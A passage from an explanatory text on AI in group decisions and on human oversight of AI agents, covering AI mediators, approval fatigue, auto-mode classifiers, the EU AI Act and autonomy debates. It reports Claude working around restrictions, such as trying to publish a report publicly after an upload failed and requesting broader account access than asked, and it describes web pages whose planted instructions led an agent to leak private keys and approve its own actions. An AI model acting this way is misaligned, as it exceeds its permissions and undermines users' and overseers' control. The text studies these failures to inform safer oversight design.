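| Ben | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Lima has the highest total, but Ana would hate it. If the aim is to protect whoever likes the choice least, Rome is best. Adding up the scores also assumes that Ana's 10 means the same as Ben's, and it lets people gain by exaggerating. Ben could give Lima 1 and Rome 0 without changing his ranking, and his favourite, Oslo, would then win with 18 points.

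The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the rule respects every unanimous preference, compares two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoids giving one person all the power.

The friends therefore need another rule, and choosing it is a value judgement that their preferences about cities don't settle. They could draw lots, or take turns so that over three holidays each of them gets a first, a second and a third choice. An assistant can explain the possible rules, but it should do so before revealing which city each rule selects. Otherwise each friend may support the rule that picks their favourite, and they will be back to the same disagreement.

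### The Habermas Machine

Sometimes a group has to agree on a text, such as a policy or a set of house rules, and has no fixed list of options to rank. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator for this purpose and tested it on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

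A group typically has five members, who never talk to one another directly. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. It learned from earlier participants' rankings, with the same kind of formula that OPEN uses to predict a choice between two articles. The program then combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winning statement.

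To combine them, it uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that can resolve many cycles. Let $d(X, Y)$ be the number of voters who prefer $X$ to $Y$. A chain of majority victories from $X$ to $Y$ is only as strong as its weakest link, and $p(X, Y)$ is the strength of the strongest chain:

$$p(X, Y) = \max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\; \min_{\text{links } (A, B)} d(A, B).$$

$X$ ranks above $Y$ if $p(X, Y) > p(Y, X)$. Suppose nine people vote, and Rome beats Oslo 7–2, Oslo beats Lima 6–3, and Lima beats Rome 5–4. Lima's direct victory over Rome has a strength of 5, but the chain from Rome through Oslo to Lima has a strength of 6. Rome therefore ranks above Lima and wins. Here the method sets aside the narrowest majority, which is Lima's over Rome. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, all three majorities are the same size, so the method produces a three-way tie.

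The Schulze method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all of them.

In the experiments, the program repeated this simulated election to produce several statements. The members rated and ranked these, and the Schulze method picked a winner from their real rankings. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winner. The program used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the winning revised statement. The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

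### Better statements and closer views

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the statements' greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

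The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups (1,692 participants), people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked those statements below the ones that used the critiques.

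Participants' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 60–40 scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It seemed to increase when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from mediation in general than from the AI.

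The results for minorities were more mixed. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much each side had influenced the group statement. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But the majority gained supporters in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%. The weight measures only which way a statement leans, not whether it includes the minority's reasons, and outside raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in this respect.

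The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose by a similar amount. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country grew from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine does not check facts, so people may have come to agree more without becoming better informed.

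### Agreement that settles little

All these results concern statements of opinion, which nobody had to act on. People can all support a statement because it leaves out the point they disagree on. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all endorse "We want a week abroad with good food and plenty to see" and still not know which flights to book.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he points out that Habermas himself did not argue for organising deliberation around the goal of consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. In a later essay, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) add that such a statement could list what the group agrees on and what it still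 disputes, as an agenda for further negotiation or a vote. They see the machine's statements as non-binding proposals, and warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could make them short and bland.

Experience with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of absent users, supports this concern. The agents write opinions and candidate statements, rank the candidates, and use the Schulze method to pick a winner. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement for ten of the site's discussions. In one alternative, a single model read all the opinions and wrote a specific proposal. Two other models judged how well each statement represented the participants compared with a standard summary, and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

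| Method and judge | Preferred to the standard summary | Ease of acting on it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' vote, GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| Agents' vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| Specific proposal, GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| Specific proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Both judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, rated the agents' winning statements as more representative but harder to act on. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings suggest that a specific proposal loses a great deal of representativeness, while Claude's suggest that it loses very little. Nobody asked the users, so the size of the trade-off remains uncertain.

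Seeking common ground may also do harm if a group is already one-sided. Discussion among like-minded people can push them towards more extreme views, an effect called group polarization. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 16 students in the Netherlands discuss two climate policies in groups of four: compulsory energy improvements for homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. In one session, an AI summarised the discussion and suggested compromises. In the other, it used a survey of over 12,000 people to find a viewpoint that nobody in the group had expressed, and argued for it with evidence.

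With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the AI that added missing viewpoints, most groups became more moderate, and participants reported learning more. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful about treating greater agreement as success. Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive. They had no groups without an AI, so the two groups that polarized might have done so anyway. The students also did not have to make a joint decision.

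Some public consultations avoid the problem by mapping the range of opinions instead of looking for a single statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tools that sort thousands of contributions into themes while keeping minority positions visible. Engaged California, a government programme of this kind, first dealt with how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. A map of opinions shows officials where people disagree, but the officials are still responsible for the decision.

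### Votes that people never cast

The Habermas Machine predicts how participants would rank 16 statements so that they don't have to read and rank them all several times. These predictions determine which statements people see, and people then vote on those themselves. A wrong prediction can still cause harm, because a group cannot choose a compromise that the program has already discarded. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or who don't write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking them a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain.

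Accurate predictions also depend on people giving honest opinions. Participants had little to gain from misstating their views because nobody would act on the result. If a real budget were at stake, some might misstate them, as Ben could misstate his scores. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the system would perform in that case.

Habermolt relies much more on prediction, because its agents can take part without their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later joins discussions that it thinks the notes cover. Low and colleagues found that opinions written from these notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the specific topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The models may have been filling gaps in the notes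 with their own usual answer. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the people who gave them may have differed from the rest.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email invites them to do so. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and nothing on the site shows which. A correction changes the agent's future opinions but not those it has already submitted in similar discussions. A group decision based on such opinions could appear to have broad support from people who don't know it was made.

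### The mediator's influence

Whoever runs an AI mediator chooses its questions, training data and voting rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that changing the voting rule could amplify minority voices, but an operator could also change it to favour a particular result. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine's design narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo (2025) object that such projects leave the political economy of AI unquestioned.

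Tessler and colleagues looked for political bias in the Habermas Machine and found no significant link between the direction its statements leaned and the direction people's views moved. This is reassuring, but it covers only one system and one set of questions, and a mediator can also influence a group without taking sides.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found such an influence on decisions about real donations. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three helped decide how the researchers divided $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, and then each made a final split. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the payments, which is a debatable rule.

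The larger study, with 225 groups, compared discussions without an AI to discussions with one of two AI facilitators. One mainly summarised what people had said. The other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a group agreeing before anyone had given reasons. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway. But the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other.

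Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour any charity. Judging by the transcripts, they often repeated one member's unusual proposal in a neat, official-sounding form, and the other members then treated it as a reference point. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so other experiments should check it. Still, both facilitators moved the same charity's share in the same direction, and neither shift is likely to be due to chance.

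Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. However, members' contributions remained as unequal as before, and people did not report feeling more heard (the average rating was 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one). Satisfaction surveys would therefore not have revealed the effect on the payments. The three people in a chat could not have noticed it either, because it appears only in the average over many groups. To find such an effect, an operator or outside auditor has to run the same kind of discussion many times, with and without the AI, and compare what the groups decide.

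## Approving, interrupting and correcting an AI that acts

The AI mediators for group decisions only write text, and people decide what to do with it. An agent acts on its own, so a misunderstanding can lead it to buy something or delete a file before anyone notices. An oversight protocol sets in advance when a person reviews, approves, stops or reverses what an AI does. The protocol applies however confident the agent is, whereas the machine in the off-switch game deferred to a fallible person only while it was unsure enough about what the person wanted.

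*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that combines several such controls. The prototype can browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent writes a plan and assigns each step to a more specialised agent or to the user. The researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, and watched twelve people use it for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Current agents are more capable but still rely on the same kinds of control.

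### Agreeing a plan and setting limits

Magentic-UI asks a question if a request is unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes in a message, and the agent carries out the plan only after the user accepts it. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official one, and can correct the plan before the agent searches Amazon. Seven of the twelve study participants edited plans, usually to add their own preferences.

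The user has to read the plan, which is quick if the plan is short. In tests by Mozannar and colleagues, the typical plan had two steps, but some had nine, and the researchers warn that editing may become too much work as plans grow. An accepted plan also describes only loosely what the agent will do. A step such as "find the latest papers" involves many clicks, and the agents often did more within a step than its description suggested. They could also change their approach during a step without telling the user. Three participants complained that the agent ignored changes they had made to the plan.

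The user can set firmer limits by listing the websites that the agent may visit. If the agent needs another one, it asks, giving the address, the page title and the reason. The agent also works in a sealed-off part of the computer, with a fresh browser that isn't logged in to any account. This protects the user's data but makes the agent less convenient, since it can't check an order or a calendar until the user logs in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same trade-off for the company's programming agent, Claude Code, where isolation is safe but requires the user to configure each new capability.

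Mozannar and colleagues tested these limits with 24 risky scenarios, including a fake browser update and web pages containing instructions aimed at AI systems. No attack worked with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, such instructions led the agent to send out private keys. They also led it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so requiring approval protects the user only if the agent can't give that approval itself.

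People also weaken an agent's limits themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover, for example, every Python command, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A user who writes such a rule to avoid a few harmless prompts may not realise how much it permits.

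### Approving risky steps

Some actions deserve a separate check even when they are part of an agreed plan. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action by whether people can undo it. Scrolling never requires approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button can open a menu or complete a purchase, so a language model decides whether that click requires approval. When approval is needed, the user sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

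Participants wanted this check for payments, but half thought it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan just after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no that would let them redirect the agent.

The check can fail if the model misjudges a click. It is meant to catch actions that are harmful or hard to undo, so it might miss a refundable booking at the wrong hotel. A well-chosen prompt also helps only if the person reads it.

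### Two harmful commands among two hundred

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users now approve 97% of the prompts, compared with 93% in earlier Anthropic data cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. These figures alone don't prove that people are careless, since an attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

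Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

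Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session, and two of the commands, at random points, are harmful. If the reviewer catches 17% of harmful commands among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the average chance of catching one is

$$0.25 \times 17\% + 0.75 \times 5\% = 8\%.$$

The chance that both get through is then about 0.92², or 85%. At five seconds per prompt, reviewing all 200 takes nearly 17 minutes. Approval was the right answer for 198 of them, so the reviewer has little reason, from experience, to slow down.

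The next table compares this with other arrangements. The rows with 20 prompts show the case where a filter removes 180 harmless requests and keeps both harmful ones. The 80% figure for a very attentive reviewer is invented.

| Arrangement | Harmful commands caught, on average | Chance that both get through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, attention falls from 17% to 5% | 0.16 of 2 | 85% |
| 20 prompts, reviewer catches 17% | 0.34 of 2 | 69% |
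| 20 prompts, reviewer catches 80% | 1.6 of 2 | 4% |

Cutting the number of prompts doubles what the reviewer catches, but the reviewer still misses most harmful commands. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even before they were tired. Some may not have understood the command, and none had their own files at stake.

People examine plans much more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject many plans more out of taste than concern about danger. That is a reason to ask about plans, because they contain choices users have opinions about, while a line of code may mean little to them.

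### Replacing the reviewer with a program

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual users, so they no longer approve each command. A classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

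The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring every command to pass both the classifier and a tester would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. At a rate of 89%, the chance that both harmful commands in the earlier example get through falls to about 1%.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the article does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The classifier also did a little worse against attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had built to defeat it, missing 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

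Of the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A classifier can compare an action with what the user has said. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch. A classifier can't check an action against a wish the user never mentioned, and the agent can learn such wishes only by asking.

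### Questions from the agent

Magentic-UI can ask the user for help during a task, such as when a product is unavailable or a website requires proof that the visitor is human. The researchers instructed it to ask only after its other agents had failed. They chose the wording of this instruction by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

The benefit was measured on 162 research questions with known answers, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user ran on either a stronger model than the agent's or the same model with a human-written plan for each question.

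| Condition | Tasks completed | Tasks on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had the written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The gain in the last row is large for so few requests, but not all of it came from the agent's questions to the user. The simulated user also commented on the plan at the start, and on 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer where the agent hadn't given one. Much of the 21.6-point improvement may therefore come from the user finishing the work. Mozannar and colleagues see their results as a lower limit, because real people can step in at any time. But real people explain less than simulated users do, which could reduce the benefit.

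An agent that asks questions only when it is stuck will not ask when it has misunderstood the user but can still proceed. When Magentic-UI looked up aquarium prices, it wrongly assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington State and carried on. Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as what their budget was for a restaurant, and two wanted it to ask all its questions at once.

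Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. This comparison doesn't measure whether the agent stops at the right moments.

### Interrupting and reversing

While Magentic-UI works, users see each step and a live view of the browser. They can pause the agent, click on the page themselves and then hand back control. Participants did this when the agent was slow or made a mistake, such as picking Monday's prices when they had asked for a weekend.

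Interrupting requires someone to notice the problem in time. One participant said that watching the agent constantly "defeats the whole purpose" of having one. Others let it run in the background, and some of them had trouble working out later what it had done. Even people who notice a possible problem may not step in. One participant saw the agent take aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust the result anyway. Running time could help people decide what to check, since on one set of web tasks the agent's median time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed.

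*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Code, found that experienced users approve less beforehand and interrupt more. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action beforehand, which leaves little to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

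The study attributes the change to users gradually gaining trust, but notes that some may instead have changed the default settings to suit themselves. Greater trust also doesn't mean that users judge the AI's actions well. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed, and users can interrupt after the damage is done.

When an interruption comes too late, the remaining option is to reverse the action. Magentic-UI keeps a record of its actions with screenshots, so the user can check the result and ask for more work. However, it can't return to an earlier step and continue from there, which four participants asked for. Reversal also depends on the user caring enough to request it. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Accepting an incomplete result is reasonable for recipes but would not be for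 invoices.

Few of the actions AI agents take are irreversible. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* cites Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, with sending an email to a customer as an example. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Nearly half of the activity in the study was software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files, so the irreversible share may be higher in other kinds of work. Acting first works well when the result is easy to change, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few irreversible actions.

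### When human oversight gives false comfort

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. People mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. But the policy reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to reject. If the system then causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green also points out that reviewers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

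A weak check is better than none if everything else stays the same, but Green argues that the check also affects whether people use the system. Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful decisions, as the testers did with dangerous commands. Harm per decision then falls to 86.4% of what it was. If the reassurance leads an agency to use the system for more than about 16% more decisions, total harm rises (1/0.864 ≈ 1.16).

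Defenders of oversight can also argue that the evidence counts against particular procedures rather than human review in general. People reject plans far more often than single commands, and discussion reduced over-reliance in the admissions experiment with Deliberative AI. Green's own proposal would allow human oversight if the agency first justified using the algorithm at all and showed evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the public approved. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, which Green places on the agency.

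His argument applies less directly to personal decisions. A benefits officer who reviews an algorithm's output is looking for errors that affect someone else, whereas a traveller who reviews an itinerary is also saying what they want. Nobody else can do that for them, even if they are bad at spotting technical faults. The concern about blame still applies, because a company could point to a customer's click on "approve" when its agent buys the wrong ticket. People pay little attention to such prompts, so a click is poor evidence that the customer accepted the risk.

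### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, which Annex III lists, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices, which fall under Annex I. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

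- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

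Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so providers don't have to send reviewers a tiring stream of prompts. But it sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that accurate systems are especially hard to supervise, because people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. Telling reviewers about this tendency may not help much. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

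None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that books holidays or edits someone's code will usually not count as high-risk, so its users depend on the controls the developer provides and on how the developer trained the model to behave.

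### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover, and that they should then use good judgement while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that the new version also tells models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

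OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to determine which instructions apply. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The updated Spec also adds guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. In the earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for a vast number of people.

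Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. Like OpenAI's document, the version published in January 2026 ranks the parties whose instructions count, but it relies more on explaining its reasons to the model. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should ask when something is genuinely ambiguous, but not check in more often than a simple task requires. The constitution recommends particular caution before destructive actions. It also resembles OpenAI's document in putting human oversight ahead of the model's own view of what would be best, and it tells the model not to undermine people's ability to correct it.

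Both companies leave the model a lot of discretion over when to ask. Suppose a user wants a report finished by morning and goes to bed, and the agent then finds it can't access a folder it needs. It could look for another way in, since the user wants the report done, or respect the limit on its access by stopping and leaving a message. Guidance is most useful in cases like this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

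Models also don't always follow the guidance they have. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions Claude had taken during tests and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model may do this simply because it treats the restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task, even if it has no goal of escaping control.

A check outside the model can still catch such an action. Anthropic's article on auto mode describes another case inside the company, in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

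## Whether an AI should decide alone

Approval prompts, plans and stop buttons are all based on the assumption that a person should have some part in what an AI does. Some researchers defend that assumption for every system. Others point to experiments in which human involvement made the results worse.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role and illustrate each with the same request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

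| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to pursue. The user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for such things as a password or a yes to the report's format |
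| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before every action, or let a simple one run calculations unattended all day. Morris and colleagues instead link higher autonomy to greater capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). If Feng and colleagues are right, a developer who has shown that a model can do a job alone must still decide whether to let it.

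### What the system doesn't know

One argument against letting an AI system decide alone is that a good decision depends on what the person wants, and the system lacks that information.

Both premises are true for the traveller with a wedding to attend, but the conclusion does not follow from them. They show that the system needs the information, and once it has asked, it could book the flight without further help. The second premise is false when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with blocking fraudulent card payments.

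The argument is harder to answer when an agent works for days in changing circumstances. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on getting AI systems to act in line with human values. They judged autonomy to be one of the main reasons researchers are concerned, partly because nobody can foresee every situation an autonomous agent will get into. A person who answered all the agent's questions on Monday may have said nothing relevant to a problem it meets on Thursday. This counts against level 5, where the agent cannot come back to ask, but not against level 3.

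### Errors that nobody catches

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Their reason is that AI models make mistakes, and the more control people hand over, the more of these mistakes turn into actions before anyone can stop them. They see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, but they accept agents that leave people some control.

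Small error rates add up over a long task, as they do when a language model translates many arguments for a solver. Mistakes can also be more harmful when an agent has more access. For example, an agent that can make payments from a bank account could empty it by mistake. Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for fourteen values and found that risks to safety, privacy and security increase with autonomy. But they based this on research papers and product descriptions, and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

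The argument is weaker when it moves from saying that errors need a check to saying that a person must do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. A program can also compare two systems, and in the test with dangerous programming commands, Anthropic's classifier caught far more of them than the human testers did. But a program makes only the comparisons its designers planned, while a worried officer can think of a new one. That is a good reason to keep people in charge where a single error could be catastrophic, but a much weaker reason to do so for a restaurant booking.

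### Who answers for the decision

The argument from accountability is that a person has to decide, because when a decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, make amends and perhaps face a penalty. The other premises are that a machine can do none of this and that nobody will do it if no person made the decision.

The third premise is doubtful, because a company can answer for a machine it chose to run, just as it answers for a faulty lift. Adding a person doesn't guarantee accountability either. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" as too vague to mean much, and argues that it obscures what people and machines each do. Someone who approves hundreds of decisions without time to read them is formally responsible but has very little control. Green made the same complaint about oversight of government algorithms. The argument supports naming in advance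 a party that has the power to change or withdraw the system, but that party need not approve each decision.

### Skill and standing

People learn to make decisions by making them. If an AI decides for them, they may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes or take over when it fails, which is what makes it safe to let the AI decide alone.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The drop could mean that they learned the AI was reliable or that they stopped looking as hard. If skill does fade, Feng and colleagues suggest that people keep doing the tasks worth being good at themselves, rather than ban autonomy. For example, someone learning a language can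 write their own sentences and leave the formatting to the agent.

People have a claim to run their own lives even if a machine would run them better. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should be able to influence how a system responds when their values are at stake, instead of just receiving values chosen by others. In the study's workshops, twelve researchers who use language models imagined roles for themselves, from adjusting the model to deliberately not using it. The sample is small and came from the organisers' academic contacts, so it gives an idea of the range of roles but not of how many people want them.

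The argument from standing is that people who have to live with the result of a decision are entitled to a say in it, however accurate an AI might be. But a person who freely hands over a decision is also exercising that entitlement. The argument applies to a patient whose treatment is being decided, but not to the doctor.

### When people make the result worse

The case for letting an AI decide alone rests on the premise that, on some tasks, the system decides better than the person does, and better than the two do together. Involving the person in those tasks would make the decision worse and take up their time, so the system should decide alone.

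*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

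| Human and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Deciding here means choosing from a fixed set of options, and creating means producing something open-ended, such as a text. The gain for creating could be due to chance, as it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

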